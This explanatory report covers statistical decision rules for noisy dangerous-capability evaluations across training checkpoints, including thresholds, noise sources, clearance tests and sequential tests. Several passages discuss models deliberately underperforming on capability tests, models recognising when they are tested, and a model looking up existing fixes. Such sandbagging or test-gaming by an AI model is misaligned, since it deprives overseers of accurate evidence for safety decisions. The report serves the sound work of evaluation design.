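# Decision rules for acting on noisy dangerous-capability results across training checkpoints

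## The decision at each checkpoint

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could lead to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or automating AI research faster than people can oversee it. They run some of these tests just before a model's release and others during training. After each test during training, the developer decides whether to carry on as before or act more cautiously. Scores do not rise steadily, so near the level at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt, one result can be above that level and the next below it.

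### Checkpoints and looks

Training a large model gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that in reinforcement learning the model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Engineers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot, is a working model that evaluators can test while training continues from that point.

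A look is one evaluation of one checkpoint, followed by a decision. Developers already work this way to some extent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes testing several snapshots during training, then judging the model's risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also took a look at an early snapshot of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It recorded its view on September 23, nearly seven weeks before publishing it. The evaluators were uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

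### From a score to a threshold

Evaluators use proxy tasks because giving a model to a would-be attacker to see what happens would be unethical. In biology, the model may answer troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. In cyber operations, it may play "capture the flag", which involves breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. In AI research, it may try to make machine-learning code run faster. The score is often a success rate, the share of attempts or questions the model gets right.

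That score depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get the model to show its full ability, using prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. Safety training can hide a skill, because a model that refuses a question scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Evaluators therefore often test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. It is usually described in words rather than as a number. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A success rate of 51% alone is not enough to answer this, because someone has to decide which tasks are relevant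 and what score would meet the threshold.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) set out steps for choosing a threshold in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. Evaluators ask, in order, what decision the test is for, who might do harm and how, which ability would make the critical difference to that person, and what level of that ability is dangerous. In their example, software developers without security expertise attack critical infrastructure from the inside. The critical ability is moving from machine to machine within a network, and they propose a threshold of an AI system whose code does this and causes damage 10% of the time. They want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute over it is far more damaging once the results are in.

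Real cutoffs are similar, and real scores do land close to them. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 set two cutoffs for a set of long virology tasks. Scores below 50% ruled out a level of concern, scores above 80% ruled it in, and scores in between called for more evaluation. On 45 hard programming problems, the cutoff was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials, and the model solved 21, two short of a majority. On a suite of AI research tasks, it scored 0.604, and a score under 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold. Ten months later, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of the virology tasks, where the cutoff was 0.80. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold as worded, and treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had.

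A score near a threshold may not reflect the model's real success rate on the tasks, and that success rate may not reflect the danger described in the policy. Running more attempts at the same tasks reduces only the first uncertainty.

### What a developer can do with a result

The mildest decision is to clear the checkpoint, which means the developer judges it to be below the threshold, adds no safeguards and continues training. Every other decision is some degree of escalation. The developer can repeat the test or replace it with a better one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from an industry body, automated benchmarks take days, while closer tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results need investigating. If further testing supports the concern, the developer can tighten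 security for the rest of the training run, restrict which employees may use the model, or add technical guardrails before anyone in the company uses it.

These steps differ greatly in the computing power and time they take. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it watches. OpenAI also went further and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, after an earlier security incident and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called a six-week delay to his company's next training run "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than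 a few months apart. No test result prompted that delay, but one that did would set the company back just as much.

The people who run the tests generally do not make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders recommends whether to approve deployment, evaluate further or strengthen protections, and the company's leadership decides.

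### Ten checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints at equal intervals during a training run. At each one the evaluators give the model 200 attempts at a set of proxy tasks. The developer has settled beforehand that a success rate of 50% stands for the capability threshold. The results come in one at a time, in this order:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
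| Successes in 200 attempts | 86 | 94 | 102 | 92 | 98 | 104 | 96 | 106 | 108 | 114 |
| Score | 43% | 47% | 51% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 48% | 53% | 54% | 57% |

The simplest way to act on these numbers is the plain crossing rule, which calls for escalation when a score is 50% or more. Checkpoint 3 meets that threshold. Checkpoint 4 scores 46%, lower than checkpoint 2, so escalation no longer seems warranted. A developer who reapplied the rule at every checkpoint, tightening safeguards when the score was at least 50% and relaxing them otherwise, would change course five times during the run.

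The upward drift is easy to see with all ten scores, since the first five average 47.2% and the last five average 52.8%. At checkpoint 3, the developer has only the first three scores and can't make that comparison.

### False alarms and missed crossings

In the example, the model's true capability is the success rate the checkpoint would show over an unlimited number of attempts. Nobody observes this rate, and a score from 200 attempts can fall above or below it, partly by chance and partly for other reasons. The developer can therefore make two errors. A false alarm is escalating when the true capability is below the threshold, and a missed crossing is continuing as before when the true capability has reached it.

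Two hypothetical checkpoints have true success rates of 47% and 53%. The developer should clear the first and escalate on the second. The table shows the chance of error under four rules, assuming 200 attempts per look and no noise except random variation in the attempts.

| Rule: escalate on | False alarm when the true rate is 47% | Missed crossing when the true rate is 53% |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 45% or more | 74% | 1% |
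| A score of 50% or more | 22% | 18% |
| A score of 55% or more | 1% | 69% |
| Scores of 50% or more at two looks in a row | 5% | 33% |

Lowering the cutoff to 45% nearly eliminates missed crossings, but the developer then escalates on most harmless checkpoints that come close. Raising it to 55% does the reverse. Requiring two high scores in a row (the last line assumes the model stays the same between them) also reduces unnecessary escalations, but makes it more likely that a real crossing is missed or caught late. On the ten scores above, that rule would not trigger until checkpoint 9. If the model had crossed at checkpoint 3, the developer would have continued training for six more checkpoints without extra safeguards.

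Changing the rule cannot remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed crossings while the evidence stays the same. More evidence reduces both errors. With 800 attempts per look instead of 200, the 50% line gives a false alarm about 5% of the time and misses a crossing about 4% of the time. But evaluations take time and money, and a model whose true rate is 49.5% would still be very hard to tell from one at 50.5%.

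Which error is worse depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests erring towards more testing, since overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. That reasoning is hard to dispute when the response is another week of evaluation, but it is a weaker argument for stopping a training run on a score of 51%. False alarms can also lead to a missed crossing later. Gekker and colleagues note that an evaluation that is too strict can lose people's trust, so that they discount it when a real danger appears.

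### What to do at checkpoints 3 and 4

At checkpoint 3 the developer could pause training, tighten security and keep going, repeat the test, or wait for the next result. At checkpoint 4 the developer has to decide whether a score of 46% is a reason to undo whatever was done. The two results differ by ten successes out of 200. The model may have been lucky the first time or unlucky the second, or its ability at these tasks may have fallen. A low score can also be a warning because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, unexpectedly poor performance may mean that the test was badly set up or that the model was deliberately underperforming.

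If this were a single test of a finished model, the evaluators could run another 200 attempts and add them to the first 200. Pooling checkpoints 3 and 4 in this way gives 194 successes in 400 attempts, or 48.5%, just under the line. But that figure describes one model only if the two checkpoints are equally capable, and the developer spent the time between them trying to improve the model. For the same reason, a clearance at checkpoint 4 is little evidence about checkpoint 5 unless someone can bound how much the model has improved since. Some developers have tried to do that by testing a nearby snapshot and then using automated measures to check that later changes were small. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

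Compared with a single test before release, repeated looks make a false alarm more likely but give the developer more chances to notice a real crossing. A model whose true rate stays at 47% has a 22% chance of triggering the plain crossing rule at any one look, but about a nine in ten chance of triggering it at least once over ten looks. A developer who misses a crossing at checkpoint 3, however, can still catch it at checkpoint 4 or later.

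How much a late discovery matters depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. An undecided developer can prevent some harms, such as misuse by a criminal with few resources, by not releasing the model. Other harms can occur before release. A capable spy agency might steal the weights during training, or a model that can act on its own might do something unforeseen inside the company's systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reflects this difference by requiring safeguards before deployment at its "High" thresholds and also during development at its "Critical" ones, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model.

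The same ten scores can justify different decisions depending on the capability tested. If the 200 attempts measure how well a model coaches a novice through laboratory work, a developer unsure about checkpoint 3 can probably continue training and test again, as long as the weights are secure and few people have access. But if they measure how well the model breaks out of isolated computer systems, training to checkpoint 4 just to see whether the score falls is itself risky, and the 46% score there is only a weak reason to be less cautious.

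## Why scores fluctuate between checkpoints

Between checkpoints 3 and 4 the score fell from 51% to 46%. The cause could be the model's answers, the choice of tasks, the grading, the testing set-up or the weights. Some of these vary at random from one test to the next, so their effects tend to cancel out over a run. Others push every score in the same direction, and repeating the test does not remove their effects.

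### Random answers

A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random from the likelier options. The same checkpoint can therefore pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model with a success rate of *p* makes *n* independent attempts, its score typically misses *p* by about one standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

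With a success rate of 50% and 200 attempts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of scores land within two standard errors of the true rate, so the 51% at checkpoint 3 is consistent with any true rate from about 44% to 58%. The difference between two checkpoints' scores includes the random error in both, so its standard error is √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points. The score fell by 5 points at checkpoint 4, and a model that had not changed would show a fall at least that large about one time in six.

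The spread of the whole series is not much more informative. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and a model whose true score stayed at exactly 50% would typically produce about 3.5. The order of the scores does suggest improvement, because the low ones come early and the high ones late.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this kind of noise with 60,000 runs of AI coding agents. Six agents each attempted the same 500 software problems ten times at each of two randomness settings. With the setting unchanged, an agent's best and worst scores across the ten attempts differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and a small early difference could lead the agent to a quite different solution.

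Turning off the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero did not help much. Identical runs still had standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. At temperature zero a model should always choose the likeliest next piece of text, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic varies with how the hardware divides up the work. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, reports that 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature zero. Most of those flips would cancel out in an overall score, but the pass rate on one project went from 30% to zero.

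Averaging several attempts at each task reduces this noise but doesn't always make it small. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports scores averaged over eight attempts, yet repeated evaluations of the same checkpoint still had standard deviations from 0.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the model.

### The choice of tasks

The 3.5-point figure holds if the 200 attempts are at 200 different tasks, or if all the tasks are equally hard. Many dangerous-capability tests have a few dozen long tasks, with several attempts at each. If those tasks happen to be harder than is typical for the skill being tested, the score will be too low at every checkpoint.

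The statistical treatment goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who regards the tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The error then has two parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers. For *N* tasks with *K* attempts at each:

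standard error = √((*T* + *A*/*K*)/*N*)

Here *T* is the variance of the success rate across tasks, and *A* is the average variance of results within a task. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which gives *T* = 1/12 and *A* = 1/6. The table uses these values for the running example, assuming the 200 attempts are five at each of 40 tasks. Figures are standard errors in percentage points, and the last column assumes that the same tasks are hard for both checkpoints.

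| Test at each look | One score | Part shared by every look | Difference between two looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 40 tasks, 5 attempts each | 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| The same 40 tasks, 20 attempts each | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| The same 200 tasks, 1 attempt each | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 40 new tasks each time, 5 attempts each | 5.4 | 0 | 7.6 |

Reusing the tasks makes it easier to see whether the model has changed. An unusually hard set lowers both checkpoints' scores by the same amount, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect. The effect remains when the developer checks whether the model has reached 50%. If the model stayed the same across ten evaluations on the same 40 tasks, the average of the ten scores would still have a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 1.7 points if each evaluation used 40 new tasks.

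For the same reason, running more attempts at the same tasks has a limited effect. In the second row, four times as many attempts reduce the error of a single score only from 5.4 to 4.8 points.

If the developer defined the threshold as 50% on these particular 40 tasks, the score would have no sampling error, but the inference from score to danger still would, because the tasks are only proxies. Wang accepts measuring prediction noise alone only when the specific questions are what matters, as in a driving test with published questions.

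Wang concludes that the fluctuations in a training curve, which plots score against training time, contain no data noise (error from the choice of questions), because the model answers the same questions at every point. A smooth curve can therefore be some distance from the model's real level throughout.

Scores are even noisier when tasks are related. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions together, so the test provides less independent evidence than 9,622 unrelated questions would. Allowing for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A cyber test with ten tasks built on the same practice network could have the same problem.

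### Grading and the testing set-up

Graders make mistakes too, many of them built into the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some automatic checks rejected correct code because it lacked details the instructions never asked for. Others were loose enough to let incomplete solutions pass.

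A developer who keeps tasks with faulty checks repeats the same errors at every checkpoint evaluation. If overly strict checks make 10% of the tasks impossible to pass, a model that can do 55% of the tasks will score about 49.5%, just under the threshold. Overly loose checks raise scores, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

Scores also depend on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the tightest ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, but the extra resources also let the model use approaches that were impossible under tighter limits. On SWE-bench, another programming test, five times as much memory added only 1.5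 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, though they did not measure this.

The meaning of a score depends on how many attempts the agent gets. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry freely, but it is too high for one who would be caught after the first failure.

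The format of a question can hide a model's ability. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested ten small models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The models averaged 25.9%, barely better than guessing, when they had to choose the letter of the right answer, and 37.5% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the full text of each answer. A larger model stayed near chance on the letter version for much of its training and then improved suddenly. Anyone tracking only that version would have mistaken the jump for new knowledge.

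If the developer keeps the set-up fixed, these choices shift all ten scores by a similar amount. But if an engineer moves the test to bigger machines between checkpoints 2 and 3, the scores shift only from checkpoint 3 onward, which looks like a gain in capability.

### Movement in the weights

Each training step uses a different batch of data, so ability does not rise smoothly even when the long-run trend is upward. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of a model with one billion weights on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and found that scores varied over a range of 1.7 points. The researchers also trained 20 similar models, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores differed more between these models also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints. A developer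 can therefore use saved checkpoints to gauge how much a benchmark's scores would vary between training runs, which takes far less compute than training a large model twice.

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models, each with seven billion weights, from different random starting points and saved 21 checkpoints of each. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard deviation between models at the same stage of training was 1.1 points. Sampling error was larger, with a 95% interval of about 4 points on either side of the score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Changing only the random seed, which set some starting weights and the data order, moved scores about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. Which source of variation is larger probably depends on the stage of training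 and the size of the test, since adding questions reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs.

Scores can fluctuate more during reinforcement learning. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning runs in which results varied between nearby checkpoints, with the lowest passing 14 of 19 tasks. The other runs were less steady. With only 19 tasks, one lucky pass adds about 5 percentage points, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation came from changes in the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that a small test can produce a neat ranking of checkpoints that is "mostly luck".

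These studies all used ordinary benchmarks, and several used models much smaller than today's frontier models, so their figures are best read as evidence that each kind of noise exists and is often a few points in size. Dangerous-capability tests tend to have fewer and longer tasks, which would make the noise larger.

Anthropic's account of testing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is less precise, but it does concern dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested many snapshots and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. A single checkpoint may therefore be the strongest in one domain and ordinary in another.

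Unlike the other kinds of noise, random movement in the weights changes what a checkpoint can actually do. If a chance fluctuation raises a checkpoint's true success rate to 53%, a thief who steals that copy gets a model that succeeds 53% of the time. Smoothing out such fluctuations therefore makes sense when the developer is judging the general course of training, but not when judging that particular copy.

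### Errors that run one way

Several influences mainly lower the score, and refusal is the easiest to spot. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to help run an influence campaign, so Anthropic measured that ability with a "helpful-only" version, which had no harmlessness training. Even that version was well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own. If a developer tests a helpful-only version at checkpoint 3 and a fully trained one at checkpoint 4, the score can drop without any loss of ability.

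Weak elicitation is harder to detect, because nobody knows what a better attempt would achieve until someone makes it. On one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) more than doubled Opus 4.6's result. An effect that large matters much more than 3.5 points of random error. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for automating research, but thought it plausible that highly effective scaffolding could bring models close to it.

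A model might also underperform deliberately, for example because high scores would lead its developer to restrict it. To do this only on tests, it would need to recognise them. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal states seem largely able to separate tests from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. That is somewhat reassuring, but the finding comes from a behavioural assessment, and a model could act normally there and still hold back on a capability test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of holding back. Such a check can miss a model that holds back but leaves no sign of it in the transcript.

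Leaked test material raises scores. The coding company Cursor examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successful solutions, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% with the project history sealed and internet access restricted. But when Anthropic found leaked answers in Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web-search test, correcting for them lowered one score only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

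Blocking internet access may not make a dangerous-capability result more accurate. Gekker and colleagues discuss a test in which the model must find a flaw in some code. If the flaw appears in the training data or online, the test measures how well the model exploits known flaws rather than how well it discovers new ones. But real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate the danger. The developer has to decide which skill the threshold covers before calling either score biased.

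How developers choose which result to report can also raise the score. Anthropic often reports whichever Opus 4.6 snapshot scored highest, as a deliberate precaution. The highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. In the running example, if a model's true rate stayed at 47%, its best score over ten looks would average about 52%. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports results for about 20 checkpoints per run. The best checkpoint beat the average of the last five by 5.5 to 13.6 points, depending on the training method, although part of that gap came from a real decline late in training. Reporting the maximum makes sense for a developer more worried about missing a danger than about a false alarm, as long as the cutoff accounts for the inflation.

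These biases can also change during training. A model may get better at recognising tests while also improving at the tasks. If its real ability rises by one point per checkpoint and the amount it holds back rises by the same, the scores stay flat.

### What more testing can fix

Running more attempts at each task reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers. Adding tasks reduces that noise too, along with the error from testing only a sample of possible tasks. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour under test and can turn uncertain answers into fixed right or wrong ones. In his example, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of tasks, which more attempts cannot reduce.

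Evaluators can compare two checkpoints task by task instead of comparing their overall percentages. Wang did this for two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. The gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a difference. Averaging each task's results over five neighbouring checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence. Pairing is less useful for deciding whether a score is above a fixed threshold such as 50%, because a threshold has no task results to pair with. It could still help a developer who understands the real-world danger of an older model well and wants to know whether the new checkpoint is clearly better than that model.

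Averaging over checkpoints reduces noise from changes in the weights as well as from random answers. Heineman and colleagues averaged scores from the end of training and used them to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. For the average of 30 tests, this raised prediction accuracy slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, instead averaged the weights of the last four checkpoints to make a single model for testing. Scores then rose more steadily over the run on 13 of 14 benchmarks. These results don't show whether averages make good alarms. The merged model is not one that the developer would release or a spy would steal, and an average lags behind the newest checkpoint when ability is rising quickly.

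More data does not remove a bias and can make its consequences worse. Suppose a checkpoint would succeed 53% of the time with good elicitation, but succeeds only 48% of the time with the evaluators' weak prompts. The plain crossing rule then misses the crossing 69% of the time with 200 attempts and 86% of the time with 800, because the larger sample keeps the score closer to 48%, which is below the 50% threshold. Without the bias, the same increase in attempts would make missed crossings much rarer.

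To reduce bias, evaluators have to change the test by building better scaffolds, testing helpful-only versions, repairing broken tasks, reading transcripts, and blocking access to leaked answers where the threshold calls for original work. Scores from the changed test are not comparable with earlier ones, but evaluators can rerun saved checkpoints on the new test. For example, if they improve their scaffold after checkpoint 5, they can rerun checkpoints 3 and 4 with it to see how much of any jump came from the scaffold.

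## Testing one checkpoint: fixed samples and sequential tests

The 51% score at checkpoint 3 is consistent with true rates on both sides of the threshold. Whether the developer should escalate depends on which conclusion requires strong evidence. A developer who escalates only on strong evidence of a crossing would continue as before, while one who clears a checkpoint only on strong evidence that it is below the threshold would escalate.

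### The burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data make it hard to believe. Testers usually reject it if, were it true, a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur no more than 5% of the time. In a crossing test, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is 50% or lower, so the developer needs evidence that the model has passed the threshold. In a clearance test, it is that the true rate is 50% or higher, so the developer needs evidence that the model is still below the threshold.

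A model with a true rate of exactly 50% has a 3.8% chance of getting 113 or more successes in 200 attempts, and slightly more than a 5% chance of getting 112 or more. The crossing test therefore requires at least 113 successes (56.5%). By symmetry, the clearance test requires 87 or fewer (43.5%). Only checkpoint 10, with 114 successes, passes the crossing test, and only checkpoint 1, with 86, passes the clearance test. Checkpoint 2 fails the clearance test at 47%, because a model exactly at the threshold would score that low or lower about 22% of the time.

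The other eight scores pass neither test, so the developer follows its default. If the default is to continue, the developer trains to checkpoint 10 without new safeguards. If the default is to escalate, the developer adds the safeguards at checkpoint 2, and no later score justifies removing them.

A failed crossing test is easy to mistake for a clearance, because "crossing not shown" sounds a lot like "no crossing". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns experiments on how much AI helps people do harm, warns against reporting "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. It recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that an effect lies within limits they set beforehand. When only the upper limit matters, an equivalence test amounts to a clearance test.

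A crossing test also gives a developer who wants to keep training a reason to test less. With 20 attempts, the test requires 15 successes, and a model with a true success rate of 60% gets that many only 13% of the time. With 200 attempts, the test flags the same model 86% of the time. A clearance test reverses the incentive, because a developer with little data can rarely clear a model.

Making clearance the default would flag many harmless checkpoints, which is the argument against it. With 200 attempts, a model whose true rate is 47% passes the clearance test only 18% of the time. The developer has in effect set the alert level at 43.5% with 200 attempts, or 47% with 800.

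Neither test protects against weak elicitation, which makes the crossing test harder to pass and the clearance test easier. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluations as setting a lower bound on capability, because a model that fails a task might succeed in other circumstances. A clearance at 95% confidence therefore means only that the success rate is below 50% on these tasks with this elicitation.

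### Showing that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, set out the clearance test for AI evaluations. They ask when *k* successes in *n* independent attempts justify the conclusion that a model's true rate is below a safety threshold *p*₀. An exact test adds up the probabilities of *k* or fewer successes for a model right at the threshold:

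P(*k* or fewer) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*₀^*i* (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to arrange *i* successes among *n* attempts. If the sum is 5% or less, the evaluators can conclude that the capability is below the threshold. For checkpoint 1, with 86 successes in 200 attempts and a threshold of 50%, the sum is 2.8%.

A test also needs power, which here means a good chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. Power depends on how far below it is and on the number of attempts:

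| True success rate | Chance of clearance, 200 attempts | Chance of clearance, 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | over 99% |
| 45% | 36% | 88% |
| 47% | 18% | 51% |
| 49% | 7% | 14% |
| 50% (at the threshold) | 4% | 5% |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for at least 95% power in its human experiments. Meeting that standard here would take about 265 attempts for a model at 40% and about 1,080 for a model at 45%, because halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

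Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The evaluators had made too few attempts to have a good chance of showing absence, even if the capability was absent. This doesn't mean the models were dangerous. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate, like the one Gekker and colleagues proposed for moving through a network. A model exactly at that threshold has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. To show at the 5% level that a model is below the threshold, the evaluators would need 29 failures in a row, or 45 failures in 46 attempts.

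Rarer events require much larger samples. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful responses takes 299 prompts without a single one. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995. Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence for sufficiently rare harms, and that evaluators should look for a better procedure instead of a longer list of prompts. In a hypothetical example, a red-team campaign, which tries to provoke harmful outputs, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If unsafe models produced harmful output once in a thousand prompts and safe ones half as often, an ordinary benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds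 by the same factor.

This arithmetic depends on the attempts being independent. If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, all 200 failures in effect follow from one decision. Kaur points out that further attempts then cannot add information beyond what that decision reveals.

Testing several capabilities at once requires a stricter cutoff for each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections, and the simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error equally among the tests. If a developer tests five capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them, each test is allowed a 1% chance of error. The cutoff for 200 attempts then falls from 87 successes to 83, and checkpoint 1 no longer passes.

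*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections because strict ones "can hide real risks". The two papers seem to disagree because they are correcting for different errors. Making a crossing test stricter hides risks because the test is more likely to miss real crossings, while making a clearance test stricter reduces the chance of clearing a checkpoint that has crossed the threshold.

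### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

In the tests so far, the evaluators choose the number of attempts in advance and look at the total only at the end. This wastes attempts when the answer is obvious early. When the answer is close, such as 51% at checkpoint 3, a developer will be tempted to run another 200 attempts and test all 400 together. But if the developer would have accepted a significant result after the first 200, the second test gives another chance to get one by luck and raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same problem in robotics, where researchers cannot simply add trials to an inconclusive comparison and repeat an ordinary test.

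Sequential tests allow for repeated checking from the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The tester picks two specific success rates, *p*₀ for a model that is safely below the threshold and *p*₁ for one that is clearly above it. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the tester calculates how much more probable the results are at the higher rate:

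LR = (*p*₁/*p*₀)^*s* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^*f*

This is the likelihood ratio. Testing continues while it stays between two boundaries. At or above the upper boundary *A*, the tester concludes "above", and at or below the lower boundary *B*, "below". Let α be the permitted chance of a false alarm at *p*₀ and β the permitted chance of a missed crossing at *p*₁. Wald's boundaries are:

*A* = (1 − β)/α  and  *B* = β/(1 − α)

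To see where *A* comes from, consider every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary. Each is at least *A* times as probable at *p*₁ as at *p*₀, because that is what reaching the boundary means. Adding the sequences up, the total chance of ending there is also at least *A* times as large at *p*₁:

P(ends "above" at *p*₁) ≥ *A* × P(ends "above" at *p*₀)

If the left side is 1 − β and the false-alarm probability on the right is α, then *A* = (1 − β)/α makes the two sides equal. The same argument for sequences that end at the lower boundary gives *B*. The actual error rates only approximately equal α and β because the ratio moves in jumps and usually lands slightly beyond a boundary. But the false-alarm rate is always at most α/(1 − β), and the missed-crossing rate is always at most β/(1 − α). When both targets are 5%, neither rate can exceed 5.3%.

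Suppose the developer chooses 45% and 55%, with a 5% chance of each error. Each success multiplies the ratio by 55/45, or 11/9, and each failure multiplies it by 9/11. A success and a failure cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The upper boundary is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and (11/9)^14.7 is about 19. The developer therefore stops when successes and failures differ by 15.

| True success rate | Chance of ending "above" | Average number of attempts |
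|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 75 |
| 45% | 4.7% | 136 |
| 47% | 14% | 179 |
| 50% | 50% | 225 |
| 53% | 86% | 179 |
| 55% | 95.3% | 136 |
| 60% | 99.8% | 75 |

A fixed test with the same 5% error rates needs about 268 attempts, so the sequential test takes about half as many on average when the true rate is 45% or 55%. Wald's formulas give averages of 132 attempts at those rates and 215 at 50%, which are slightly too low because the formulas ignore how far the test overshoots its stopping boundary. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes the sequential test for checking whether an AI agent has got worse, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average when the true rate is 45% or 55%.

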